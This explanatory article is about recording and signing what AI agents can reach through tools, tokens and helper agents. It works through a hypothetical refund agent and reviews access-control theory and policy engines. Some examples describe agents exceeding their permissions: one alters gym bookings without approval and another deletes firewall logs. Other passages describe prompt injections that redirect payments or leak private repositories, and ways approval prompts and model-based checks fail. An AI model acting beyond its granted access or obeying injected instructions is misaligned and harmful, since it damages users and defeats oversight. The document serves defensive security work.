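# Runtime capability-state attestation for AI agents: what the signed record should contain and how an auditor tests it

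## What AI agents are connected to, and why anyone would sign a record of it

Runtime capability-state attestation means recording everything an AI agent could bring about at a given moment, in a form that other people can reproduce, and having someone sign the record. "Capability" here means access, whereas AI developers usually use the word to mean a model's skill. A weak model with the key to a payroll system has a large capability in this sense, while a very able model with no tools or network connection has almost none.

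No standards body appears to have published anything under the name "runtime capability-state attestation". The idea combines access control (the rules on who may use which resource), remote attestation (methods for one computer to give another signed evidence about its state) and recent work on what agents may do on someone's behalf. Most of the work on agents dates from 2026, and much of it is in preprints that have not been peer reviewed.

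### What an agent is made of

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers make it into an agent by adding software that turns some of that text into actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows among the parts of such a system. The term "agent" has no settled definition. In a letter to the US government, Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, acknowledged this and loosely described agents as systems that determine what actions to take and then take them. For the purpose of a signed record, an agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools.

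A tool is a named operation that the software offers to the model, such as querying a database or running code. The runtime is everything around the model while it works, including the list of tools, the network connections, the checks that allow or block a call, and the sandbox, an area meant to isolate running code from the rest of the machine. The runtime also holds credentials, which are data, such as passwords or keys, that a service accepts as grounds for giving the caller access.

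Many credentials are bearer tokens, strings of characters that work for whoever presents them. *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that neither bearer tokens nor long-lived keys prove who is calling, and that people often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. This matters for agents because an agent that can read those files can also read the tokens in them.

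An agent's tools often run on other machines. Agents can discover and call these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic developed and then donated to the Linux Foundation. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), states that MCP relies mainly on OAuth to decide what an agent may do. OAuth is a standard for issuing tokens that carry limited rights. For example, a user can let a program read a calendar without giving it the password to the whole account.

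### A refund agent and one of its calls

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests, and the agent's settings page lists five tools.

| Tool | What it is for | Limit on the settings page |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Reads a customer's complaint | None stated |
| query_orders | Looks up orders in the shop's database | Read-only |
| issue_refund | Returns money to a customer | Up to $200 without approval |
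| run_code | Runs short programs that the model writes | None stated |
| ask_helper | Passes a question to a second agent | None stated |

Suppose a customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived broken. The runtime gives the model the text of the ticket and descriptions of the five tools. The model outputs a short structured text containing the tool name issue_refund, an order number and the amount. Nothing has happened yet outside the model. The runtime confirms that the tool is on the list and that $45 is under the limit. It then fetches the shop's payment token from storage and sends it with the request to the MCP server that hosts the tool. The server checks the token and instructs the payment company, which returns the $45.

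That payment is the effect, meaning a change or disclosure in the world that a call can produce. The server then reports the result to the runtime, which adds the report to the model's input text. The model produces its next output, which may be another call. The flow diagram in Booth and colleagues shows the same loop, with the agent fetching tools and resources for the model several times during a task.

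The model never handled the payment token. The runtime, the credential and the server determined what effects it could have. A more capable model in the same place would have had the same access, though it might have found more ways to use it. Replacing the token with a broader one would have widened the agent's access without changing the model. Access and skill can therefore vary separately, so an assessment of the model alone will miss what the agent has access to.

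The shop's settings page lists the agent's tools but omits two facts about what the agent can reach through them. The environment in which run_code executes programs holds a bearer token with write scope for the order database, which lets its holder change records as well as read them. The helper agent behind ask_helper can send e-mail. A manager who reads the page will wrongly conclude that the agent can look at orders but not alter them, and that it cannot write to anyone outside the shop. Every line on the page is still correct, because query_orders is read-only and no tool called send_email exists.

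Such gaps arise in ordinary ways. NIST observes that people let agents use their personal user accounts for convenience, which gives the agent all the access the person has. An agent may also find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any longer, and use them to gain further privileges. Anthropic describes an agent without e-mail access that finds it can send someone a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The user granted calendar access but probably did not think of it as permission to send messages. The operator of a remotely hosted tool can also change what the tool does after the customer has approved it, and the agent cannot detect the change.

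### What could this agent do right now, and who vouches for the answer?

A record of capability state has to answer both parts of that question. To answer the first, it must list what the agent had access to at a stated time. For the refund agent, the list would have to include the write token and the helper's e-mail account, regardless of what the settings page shows. To answer the second, the record must carry a name, which can be attached using two standard cryptographic tools.

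A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. If the procedure is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether their snapshots are identical by comparing a few dozen characters.

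A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a document, usually from its hash, using a private key that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the document has not changed since. The check does not establish whether the document's contents are true.

A signed record is useful because the people who need to know what an agent is connected to often cannot check for themselves. An insurer, an outside auditor or a business customer has no login to the shop's runtime and has to rely on what the shop tells them. The shop could send them a copy of its settings page, but the page can change the next day without leaving a trace, and no named person vouches for it. A signed snapshot lets them hold a named party to a specific claim about a specific time. If the shop's head of payments signs a snapshot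 in which the agent has no way to change orders, and an auditor later finds the write token, there is no dispute about what the shop claimed or who claimed it.

Knowing what an agent can access does not show how it will use that access. In a letter, Anthropic describes a user who asks an agent to delete all e-mails from the last month and all e-mails from a certain person. The agent deletes both sets, but the user meant only the messages that fell into both. A snapshot would have shown in advance that the agent could delete the whole mailbox, but not that it would misread the request. Still, Anthropic argues in the same letter that how much protection an agent needs depends on what it can reach and do, so a coding assistant in a sandbox needs less than an agent with write access to live systems. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in lighter rules for the harmless ones, but the reasoning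 seems sound, and applying it requires knowing what the agent can reach.

### Who is asking

The May 2026 joint guidance from the six cyber agencies comes closest to an official demand for this kind of knowledge. It relies largely on invented scenarios, one of them much like the shop's. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account information. It adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can use account functions that should require a fresh check each time, and then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In a second scenario, an organisation checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent.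 An attacker who gets in through a low-risk tool inherits those permissions and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because everything happened under a trusted agent's identity.

These stories were written to teach, and they do not show how often such things happen. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant that changed entries in a gym-booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The agency correctly treats the case as one of an agent pursuing its goal in an unintended way, but access was also a problem, since the booking system evidently accepted changes that the gym's rules forbade.

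To reduce these risks, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that operators give agents only the privileges their task requires, log every privilege change and audit regularly for drift, the gradual departure of actual privileges from approved ones. An audit for drift needs an earlier state to compare with the present one, but the guidance prescribes no form for recording it. The attestation it recommends is cryptographic proof that an agent is running the expected, unmodified code. The refund agent could pass that test with the write token in its code runner's environment, because the token is data and its presence doesn't change the code.

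The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. One of their own scenarios suggests that organisations following this advice still need a record of access, because a task that looks low-risk can come with risky access. In the scenario, an agent has broad write access to the file system for the routine job of installing software patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

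In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). According to NIST's announcement (2026), the center sought comments on ways to "constrain and monitor the extent of agent access" in deployment, among other topics. A month later, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds worked examples of security practice, issued the concept paper on agent identity. In it, Booth and colleagues ask, among other open questions, how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, whether authorisation policies can adjust when an agent gains new tools, and how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action. A record of capability state is broader than proof of authority for a single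 action, because it covers every action open to the agent, including those that nobody meant to authorise.

NIST's summary of the comments on agent security, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports broad agreement that agents bring new threats and that worry about security is holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting, and they saw a role for government in guidance, information-sharing and promoting standards. The respondents chose to comment, and some of them sell security products, so their agreement shows what interested parties want but is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

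Individual replies address access more directly. BSA, a trade association of software companies, told NIST that agents' switching between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, wrote that agents expect fine-grained results from access-management systems that are still maturing. It focused on the gap between that expectation and what organisations have put in place. The shop's manager is an example of this gap, because the settings page is correct but the manager misunderstands the agent.

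None of this has yet produced an agreed standard for the record, and the six agencies call the relevant standards immature. The NIST project on agent identity was still at an early stage in November 2026, when its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI). NCCoE had released a summary of the comments on its concept paper and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference talk for 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) counts more than 600 formal responses.

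There is a case for not rushing to standardise the record. Anthropic warns that overly prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best, and a record format based on today's tool lists might well become outdated. The NIST project is also unlikely to provide a complete answer soon, because Booth and colleagues limit its first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over them and can see more of what they do. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, so outsiders who must decide whether to trust another company's agent will have to wait, even though they have the most use for a signed record.

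## Which tools and effects count as reachable

Anyone writing such a record, with or without a standard, must first decide what to include. The shop's manager used the list of tools because the settings page showed it. But people use "what the agent can do" to mean at least four sets, and for the refund agent all four differ.

| Set | What it contains | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Tools that the runtime shows to the model | The five tools on the settings page |
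| Granted | Actions that someone explicitly permitted this agent to take | Reading tickets and orders, refunding up to $200, running code, asking the helper |
| Reachable | Effects that the agent could produce by any route at that moment | The effects of those actions, plus changing orders and sending e-mail |
| Exercised | What the agent actually did | Reading one ticket and refunding $45 |

The reachable set of tools and effects is the agent's capability state, which the record has to describe. It is the hardest part of the record to collect because no single file or screen contains all of it.

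The granted set is more useful if it includes only what someone permitted this agent to do. One could argue that the shop granted write access when someone there issued the token with write scope, but nobody decided that the refund agent should change orders. Comparing the granted and reachable sets then shows what the shop overlooked.

The sets are not all nested. If the payment company cancels the shop's payment token overnight, refunds are still listed and granted the next morning but are no longer reachable. Changing an order is reachable although nobody listed or granted it. Any effect the agent exercised must have been reachable at the time. An auditor can therefore conclude from a log of small refunds that refunds were possible, but not that anything else was impossible.

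The gaps between the sets can be wide. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers store code in repositories. The user signs in with an older kind of token that covers every repository the user can open. With it, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. The paper also cites a vendor's analysis of accounts across several cloud services, which found that the accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Vendors' figures deserve some caution, but a large gap is unsurprising because people grant access in advance for tasks that may never come up.

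### Permission and authority

The refund agent gets much of its reach from the token and the helper rather than from its own tools. In *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on secure programming, Miller (2006) distinguishes permission, which is what a party may do directly, from authority, which is what it can bring about, including through others.

In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file and Bob does not. But Bob may send messages to Alice, and she writes whatever text he asks for into the file, so he has the authority to write to it. Permission depends only on who currently holds which rights, while authority also depends on how everyone in between behaves. If Alice started ignoring Bob's messages, he would lose his authority although nobody's permissions had changed. Miller defined both terms informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited*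 (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions.

The refund agent is in Bob's position and the helper in Alice's. The agent has no e-mail account, but if the helper sends what the agent asks it to send, the agent has the authority to send e-mail.

Miller compares several ways of estimating access. Reading the current permissions is trivial, but he considers it an unsafe basis for approving a policy because it leaves out indirect access. Working out a party's exact authority is intractable because it depends on what every program along the way will do. A workable alternative is to assume that every party passes on everything it can. The resulting set is easy to calculate and certain to contain the true set, but it will also contain routes that nobody would open. Taking the known behaviour of some programs into account gives a smaller set, which is still safe if those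 programs behave as assumed.

In the refund agent's case, the choice of assumptions matters most for the helper. If the shop's mail server rejects any message from the helper's account to an outside address, the record can leave out e-mail to outsiders and name the server's check as an assumption. If the shop has only instructed the helper's model not to write to outsiders, the record should count such e-mail as reachable. Parkinson and colleagues draw a similar line. They treat the model, everything in its input and any sub-agents as potentially hostile, and they trust the component that issues credentials and the limits that each service enforces for itself. This seems right, because a sentence hidden in a customer's complaint could lead the model to send such an e-mail, but the mail server would still reject it.

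### Calculating reach step by step

The closure of a set under some rules is what one gets by applying the rules again and again until they add nothing new. To calculate an agent's reach this way, an auditor starts with what the agent has directly and calls this set R₀. The auditor then writes down rules of the form "whoever has A and B can get C". Each pass adds everything that the rules yield from what is already in the set:

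Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {c : some rule yields c and all its conditions are in Rₖ}

When a pass adds nothing, the calculation is finished. For the refund agent it takes four passes.

| Pass | What the agent has | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Its own runtime | The five tools |
| 1 | run_code | The write token in the environment where the code runs |
| 1 | query_orders | Customers' names, addresses and purchases |
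| 1 | ask_helper | A second agent that acts on requests |
| 2 | The token, run_code and a network route to the database | Changing orders |
| 2 | The helper, which has an e-mail account | Sending e-mail |
| 3 | Customers' data and e-mail | Sending customers' data out of the shop |
| 3 | Changing orders and issue_refund | Refunding more than a customer paid |
| 4 | All of the above | Nothing |

For the last effect in pass 3, we assume that the refund server checks each refund against the price recorded in the order. An agent that can change that record can bypass the check, but the $200 limit still applies.

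The calculation can also be used to test repairs. The token gives write access only if the code runner can connect to the database, so blocking that connection removes both order changes and inflated refunds from the result. Removing query_orders from the tool list does not protect customers' data here, because the write token also allows reading. The agent can still get the data by running code and send it out through the helper.

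If the auditor works from a fixed list of n possible items, the calculation always ends. Every pass except the last adds at least one item, so there can be at most n + 1 passes. The order in which the auditor applies the rules does not affect the result, because nothing leaves the set. However, the result can be incomplete if a rule is missing. A collector that has no rule about code reading its own environment will miss the token and still finish normally. The result also describes a single moment, since someone could add a new credential an hour later.

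### Combinations of tools

Sending customers' data out of the shop appears only in the third pass because no single tool can do it. The agent's job includes both reading orders and asking the helper for things. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, a preprint from July 2026, describes the general problem, in which tool calls that are each authorised can form a sequence whose total permissions exceed what any one policy intended. This can happen without a broken tool or a stolen password.

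The number of possible tool combinations also grows faster than the number of tools. An agent with 15 tools has 210 ordered pairs of different tools and 2,730 ordered triples. Order matters because an agent can leak what it read only if it sends something after reading. A blog post, tianpan.co's *Tool-Composition Privilege Escalation*, uses the same example, rounded to two hundred pairs, to argue that a team reviewing tools one at a time releases far more than the 15 things it reviewed. Most of the 210 pairs are probably harmless, but reviewing tools individually doesn't show which ones are.

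In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often skills that are safe alone become unsafe together. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to coding assistants. The researchers collected 1,520 of them from ClawHub, a public registry, and used a scanner to label each with up to eight kinds of access, such as reading files or sending data over the network. They then defined ten forbidden combinations of access. None of these combinations appeared in 651 of the skills when each was checked alone. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and the scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs for a forbidden combination.

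Most of those flags were false alarms. A human auditor, helped by two language models, checked 200 cases in which a pair matched a forbidden combination. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). That still implies about 14,400 real risks in one registry, all of which a check of single skills would miss. The scanner finds access by matching text patterns, and the study assumes a runtime with no barriers between skills, so the estimate is weak evidence about any particular agent. Still, the problem is common enough to look for, and someone has to check the pairs that an automatic search flags.

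Wang and colleagues also cite a mathematical result by Spera showing that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. For example, the helper alone can send e-mail but has no customer data, while the refund agent without the helper has the data but no e-mail. An auditor therefore has to merge the two starting sets before applying the rules, rather than calculate each agent's reach separately and combine the results.

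The starting set should also include what the agent has already read. If the shop withdraws both query_orders and the token after the agent has looked up a hundred orders, those orders may still be in the model's input, and the agent can send them to the helper in its next message. Parkinson and colleagues handle this by making certain properties "sticky": once an agent has held access to sensitive data, their scheme treats it as having that data until the session ends and the runtime discards the model's input.

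Reading can be a problem even without sending, because facts from different sources may together reveal something that neither source contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines cases where a sensitive conclusion follows only from combining the results of several tools. In the shop, an order for a cot and a ticket asking for delivery before March may suggest that a customer is pregnant. No closure calculation will list every such conclusion, but the record can at least state which sources the agent can read together, so that a person who knows the data can judge what they might reveal.

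### Code runners, tools found later and unlikely routes

Rules of the form "A gives B" work for tools with a fixed purpose, but not for run_code, which can execute any program the model writes. Since nobody can list all possible programs, the record should instead list the files, credentials and network addresses available to run_code. A program in a working sandbox can affect only those. The record should also count as reachable everything that the services at those addresses allow someone with those credentials to do. For the refund agent, that means every operation the order database permits to the holder of the write token.

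This also explains why blocking a named tool may change very little. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) found in *AuthorityLens* that one coding agent could bring about the same outcomes in its planning mode as in its ordinary mode. The planning mode restricts file editing but leaves the shell (a program that runs typed commands) available.

The description holds only if the sandbox works. An undiscovered flaw could open further routes, which a record cannot list, so the record should include a statement that it omits them. Miller's analysis similarly leaves out covert and side channels, which are unintended ways of passing information, such as varying how long an operation takes.

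The tool list may also grow while the agent works. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that agents can discover other agents during a run and interact with them. This growth matters for the record only if the new tools bring new effects. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) describes an inventory that one coding agent made of its own tools in a single session. The starting list missed 100 tools but no class of effect, because it already included a shell.

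An agent without a shell could gain much more from a tool it finds later. If the tool is on a server that the runtime already uses, the collector can request the server's full tool list and include it in the record. If the agent can search a public directory and connect to any server it finds there, nobody can list the tools in advance, so the record has to describe the ability to add tools, much as it describes the ability to run code. It should include which directories the agent can search, whether a person must approve a new connection, and which credentials the runtime would send to the new server. If the record left out tools because the agent had not found them yet, the agents with the most open-ended access would have the most reassuring records.

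A route should count as reachable even if the model will probably never find it, because what a model tends to do can change quickly. The refund agent may handle thousands of tickets without looking at the variables in its code environment. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks that a less powerful tool could handle. Most of them chose a more powerful one in a non-trivial share of cases, although the best stayed below 10%. After a tool failed, many models moved quickly to broader and more powerful tools. If query_orders stops working, an agent that has ignored a token for months may start looking for one.

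An attacker can also point out the route, so the agent does not have to discover it by itself. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which someone placed an instruction in a public GitHub repository. A user's agent read the instruction, opened the user's private repositories and published their contents.

The likelihood of an effect also depends on the model. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues asked several models to download a program and run it. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 began to do so in all 39 trials with a direct request, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. If the shop replaced a model that refuses with one that complies, its record of reachable effects would still be correct, but a record of likely effects would immediately be wrong.

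A record of everything possible may be so long that readers stop paying attention to it. Miller acknowledges a similar problem with estimates that are too broad, which lead people to reject acceptable arrangements. Sorting the effects by how much harm they could do would help, as would showing how many steps each one takes, which the closure calculation already provides. Estimates of likelihood can be published alongside the record, but they require tests of a particular model and should not determine which effects the record includes.

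### Why "complete" needs a stated model

So far the auditor has worked from a fixed list of items. Real systems can create new files, tokens and agents, which makes it much harder to determine what is reachable. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no procedure can determine this for every system.

Their model is a table with a row for each active party, such as a running program, and a column for each thing it might use, such as a file. Each cell lists the party's rights over that thing. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the table by adding or deleting rights, rows or columns. In this model, a starting table is safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands could put that right into a cell that did not have it.

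The proof shows that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol. Each party represents one cell, and ownership links put the cells in order. A party's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, at one cell, the current state of the machine. The commands reproduce the machine's moves and create a new party whenever the machine moves onto fresh tape. One right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. A procedure that could always decide safety could therefore always determine whether a Turing machine will reach its final state, and mathematicians had already proved that no procedure can do that.

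Harrison and colleagues state that this result does not prevent anyone from proving a particular system safe, or even a whole class of systems. They show that the question is decidable if each command performs only one basic operation, though they admit that such systems are not very realistic. It is also decidable if no command can create anything, but nobody knows a fast method for the general problem in that case. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the paper, neither of which overturns the main result. One is in the proof of how hard the single-operation case is, and the other is in the link between two versions of the safety question.

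The refund agent's closure avoids the problem because its list of items is fixed and nothing leaves the set. The fixed list is essential. Bishop writes in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that safety remains undecidable in general even for systems that never delete anything, if commands can check for two rights at once and create new parties. If the helper could start further helpers and issue each one a new token, the auditor's list could keep growing and the calculation might never end.

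Some models allow unlimited creation but can still be analysed quickly because they restrict how rights can move. The best known is take-grant, which represents the system as a network of points and arrows, with rights written on the arrows. A party with a "take" right over something can acquire any right that thing has. A party with a "grant" right over something can give it any right the party itself has. The only other rules let parties create new points and remove rights. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) gives a method for analysing such a system in time proportional to its size.

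The write token fits this model well. The refund agent has a take right over its code environment, and the environment has a write right over the order database, so one application of the take rule gives the agent write access. Bishop sets out separate rules for information, which can move even when no right is transferred. If the agent can write to the helper, and the helper can write to an outside mailbox, whoever reads that mailbox can learn what the agent knows, including the contents of the orders it can read. These two steps reproduce the leak in pass 3.

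Take-grant is fast partly because it leaves out many details. A party with a grant right can pass on every right it has, and the model has no way to let some rights pass while blocking others. It also leaves out the network route that the token needs, so the orders would count as writable even if a firewall blocked that route. Overstating access is a better error in a safety record than understating it, but a shop that had installed the firewall would still object to a record that ignored it.

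In general, then, nobody can check a signer's unqualified claim that the record is "complete." The signer has to state the access model under which the list is complete: the items it covers, the rules for how access spreads, and the assumptions about how each part behaves. *AuthorityLens* similarly measures agents against a declared, finite list of outcomes, on the grounds that no finite assessment can fully cover a general-purpose system.

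For the refund agent, the claim might be that the record contains every effect on orders, payments and e-mail that follows from an attached list of rules. This assumes that the sandbox isolates the code, that the helper carries out any request, and that neither agent can create new credentials. If an auditor then finds that the helper can open the page where the shop issues database tokens, the assumption about credentials has failed, and the auditor can add the missing rule and run the calculation again.

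## How to state a privilege at the level of single actions

The closure calculation shows that the refund agent can read orders and issue refunds, but not how many orders it can read or how much money it can refund. The tools' names don't show this either. If query_orders takes an optional order number, a call with the number returns one order, and a call without it may return every order in the shop. A $45 refund goes through at once, but a $450 refund needs a person's approval. The record therefore needs an entry for each operation, including its limits.

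Sometimes only the arguments, the values that an agent passes to a tool, distinguish a legitimate call from an attack. *AJAR* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking agent whose user asks it to adjust a standing rent payment after a notice from the landlord. The correct call changes the amount of scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. An instruction hidden in the notice asks the agent to redirect payment 6, the user's Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. Both calls use the same tool, so a rule based only on tool names must allow both or block both.

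### The fields of an entry

No standard prescribes what a privilege entry should contain. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal on the Cloudflare blog, recommends that the software around an agent finalize the complete request before checking it, including the operation, the resource, the recipient and any argument that affects scope. Those details describe a single call. To show what an agent could do in a day, an entry also needs limits that span several calls, and conditions such as approval.

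An entry starts with the operation, such as reading or deleting, because one tool may offer several. The resource is what the operation acts on, and the scope is how much of that resource the agent can access. Silverlock would log both the scope the agent requests and the scope the system turns that request into. A query_orders request for "recent orders", for example, might turn into ten rows or ten thousand.

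A limit on arguments applies to each call separately. A limit on rate or total amount must specify a period and whose calls count towards it. The identity is the account under which the receiving service carries out the call, which may not be the agent's own. For approval, the entry lists who must agree (and how many people, if more than one), what they see, and whether their consent covers one call or many. Expiry is the time at which the privilege ends automatically.

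The last field records whether anyone can undo the effect. The shop can restore a deleted order from a backup, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

Here is the full entry for issue_refund. The configured values come from the settings page, and the enforced values are what an auditor might find in the runtime, on the refund server and at the payment company.

| Field | Configured | Enforced |
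|---|---|---|
| Operation | Return money to a customer | The same |
| Resource | Not stated | The shop's account at the payment company |
| Scope | Not stated | Any paid order, whether or not a ticket mentions it |
| Limit per call | $200 without approval | $200 without approval, and never more than the order's recorded price |
| Rate and total | Not stated | No limit |
| Identity | Refund agent | The shop's payment token |
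| Approval | Required above $200 | One click by anyone in customer support, who sees the amount but not the order |
| Expiry | Not stated | When someone cancels the token |
| Can anyone undo it? | Not stated | Only if the customer pays the money back |

The entry for query_orders has fewer limits:

| Field | Configured | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Read | The same |
| Resource | The order database | Orders, with customers' names and addresses |
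| Scope | Not stated | All customers and all years |
| Limit per call | Not stated | No limit; a call without an order number returns every row |
| Rate and total | Not stated | No limit |
| Identity | Refund agent | A database account that the shop's reporting software also uses |
| Approval | Not stated | None |
| Expiry | Not stated | None |
| Can anyone undo it? | Not stated | A read changes nothing in the database, but nobody can take back a disclosure |

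The write token is missing from the second table because changing an order is a separate operation with its own entry. That entry's configured value is "not permitted", and the enforced value is "any order, by running code".

### Where the values come from, and what to do when they differ

A collector has to gather these values from several places. Token scopes usually give the operation and the resource, but rarely the limits on arguments. Silverlock notes that MCP's authorisation layer does not define rules for individual tools or their arguments, so the runtime or the tool's server has to apply them. DPoP, a standard that makes a stolen token useless without a matching key, does not fill this gap because its proof covers the method and address of a web request but not the arguments inside it.

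Limits on arguments more often come from a policy engine, a program that checks each call against written rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one for agents. According to AWS's *policy schema constraints*, each MCP tool becomes one action, and a rule can use only the call's input parameters as context. A rule can therefore cap the amount of a refund, but it can cap the number of rows that query_orders returns only if the tool accepts a row limit as a parameter. Otherwise, the collector has to look at the database's grants, which list what each account may do with each table.

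Several checks may apply to the same call. On a single route, the agent can do only what every check allows. If it has two routes to the same resource, it can do whatever either route allows. For the order database:

E = (P₁ ∩ P₂) ∪ (P₃ ∩ P₄)

Here E is the enforced privilege. P₁ is what query_orders offers, P₂ is what its database account allows, P₃ is what code in the sandbox can send to the database, and P₄ is the scope of the write token. The first bracket allows only reads, but the second also allows writes, so E includes writes.

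The stated limit and the enforced limit can differ slightly, even in documentation. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the language customers use to write these rules, describes a refund tool limited to "$500 or less". The rule printed below that description requires an amount under 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The difference is harmless here, but a collector that copied the limit from the description would record the wrong one.

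A rule that isn't in force is a more serious problem. AWS lets operators set a rule to LOG_ONLY, which means the engine evaluates every request and logs the result but blocks nothing. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a similar setting for a whole gateway, the point through which an agent's calls pass. Both settings are sensible for testing new rules. But if the shop's $200 limit were in this mode, the agent could refund a $2,000 sofa without approval while the settings page still showed the limit.

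When the configured and enforced values differ, the record should contain both. The enforced value determines what the agent can do, and comparing the two shows the shop what to repair. If the collector has read a setting but has no evidence that anything enforces it, the record should list the enforced value as "not checked", and any calculation of what the agent can reach should assume the limit is absent.

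Systems also differ in how they treat an action that no rule covers, so the record should state the default. AWS's engine denies such an action, whereas a code runner typically allows it.

### Approvals, totals and decisions made by a model

An accurate approval field can still be falsely reassuring, because people may approve actions without reading the prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of these prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the rate alone does not prove that people had stopped reading them.

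The August article also reports an experiment in which the text of one prompt per session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with a model-based check, and the testers were not risking their own work, so careful users may do better. Still, the decline over a session fits Silverlock's warning that an approval people always grant becomes a "ritual".

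People do refuse requests when the question is worth their attention. According to the same article, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. The entry should therefore include how many requests each approver handles and how many they refuse. In the reach calculation, a $450 refund counts as reachable with approval, because one click is enough to allow it. The collector should also look for standing exceptions, because nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval.

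A per-call limit does not cap the total. If there are a hundred orders of $200 each, the refund agent can refund all of them, $20,000 in total, without anyone's approval. A policy engine can cap the total if it keeps a record of earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that blocks any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 or more. If each transfer is for 1,000, the third within five minutes is blocked.

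That sum covers only one session, which is a continuous run of work under one session number. AWS warns that a similar cap on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller, who can reset the count by starting a new session. If the shop's runtime starts a new session for each ticket, a cap of $1,000 per session does not limit the day's total refunds. The entry therefore has to state what the counter covers and who can reset it.

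Timing can also weaken a limit. Another AWS rule limits each approval to one transfer by checking whether a transfer has been completed since the approval. Two transfers sent at nearly the same moment could both pass, because neither would have been completed yet.

When a model decides whether a call may run, its answer can vary. Claude Code's Auto mode uses a model to judge commands that simpler rules have not already allowed. In Anthropic's March tests, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls but let through 17% of a small sample of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent.

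Sharma and colleagues tested five systems that use a model to help control agents' calls, asking each the same questions more than once. Pairs of runs agreed on 91% to 98% of the answers. In three of the systems, the model writes a policy or program that ordinary software then enforces, so a collector can attach what the model wrote to the record. If the model instead judges each call afresh, there is no such document, so the entry should name the model's version and its instructions, and state how often it allowed the call in repeated trials. Even a call allowed only once in twenty trials should be listed among the reachable effects, because an attacker can keep trying.

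### Measuring surplus privilege

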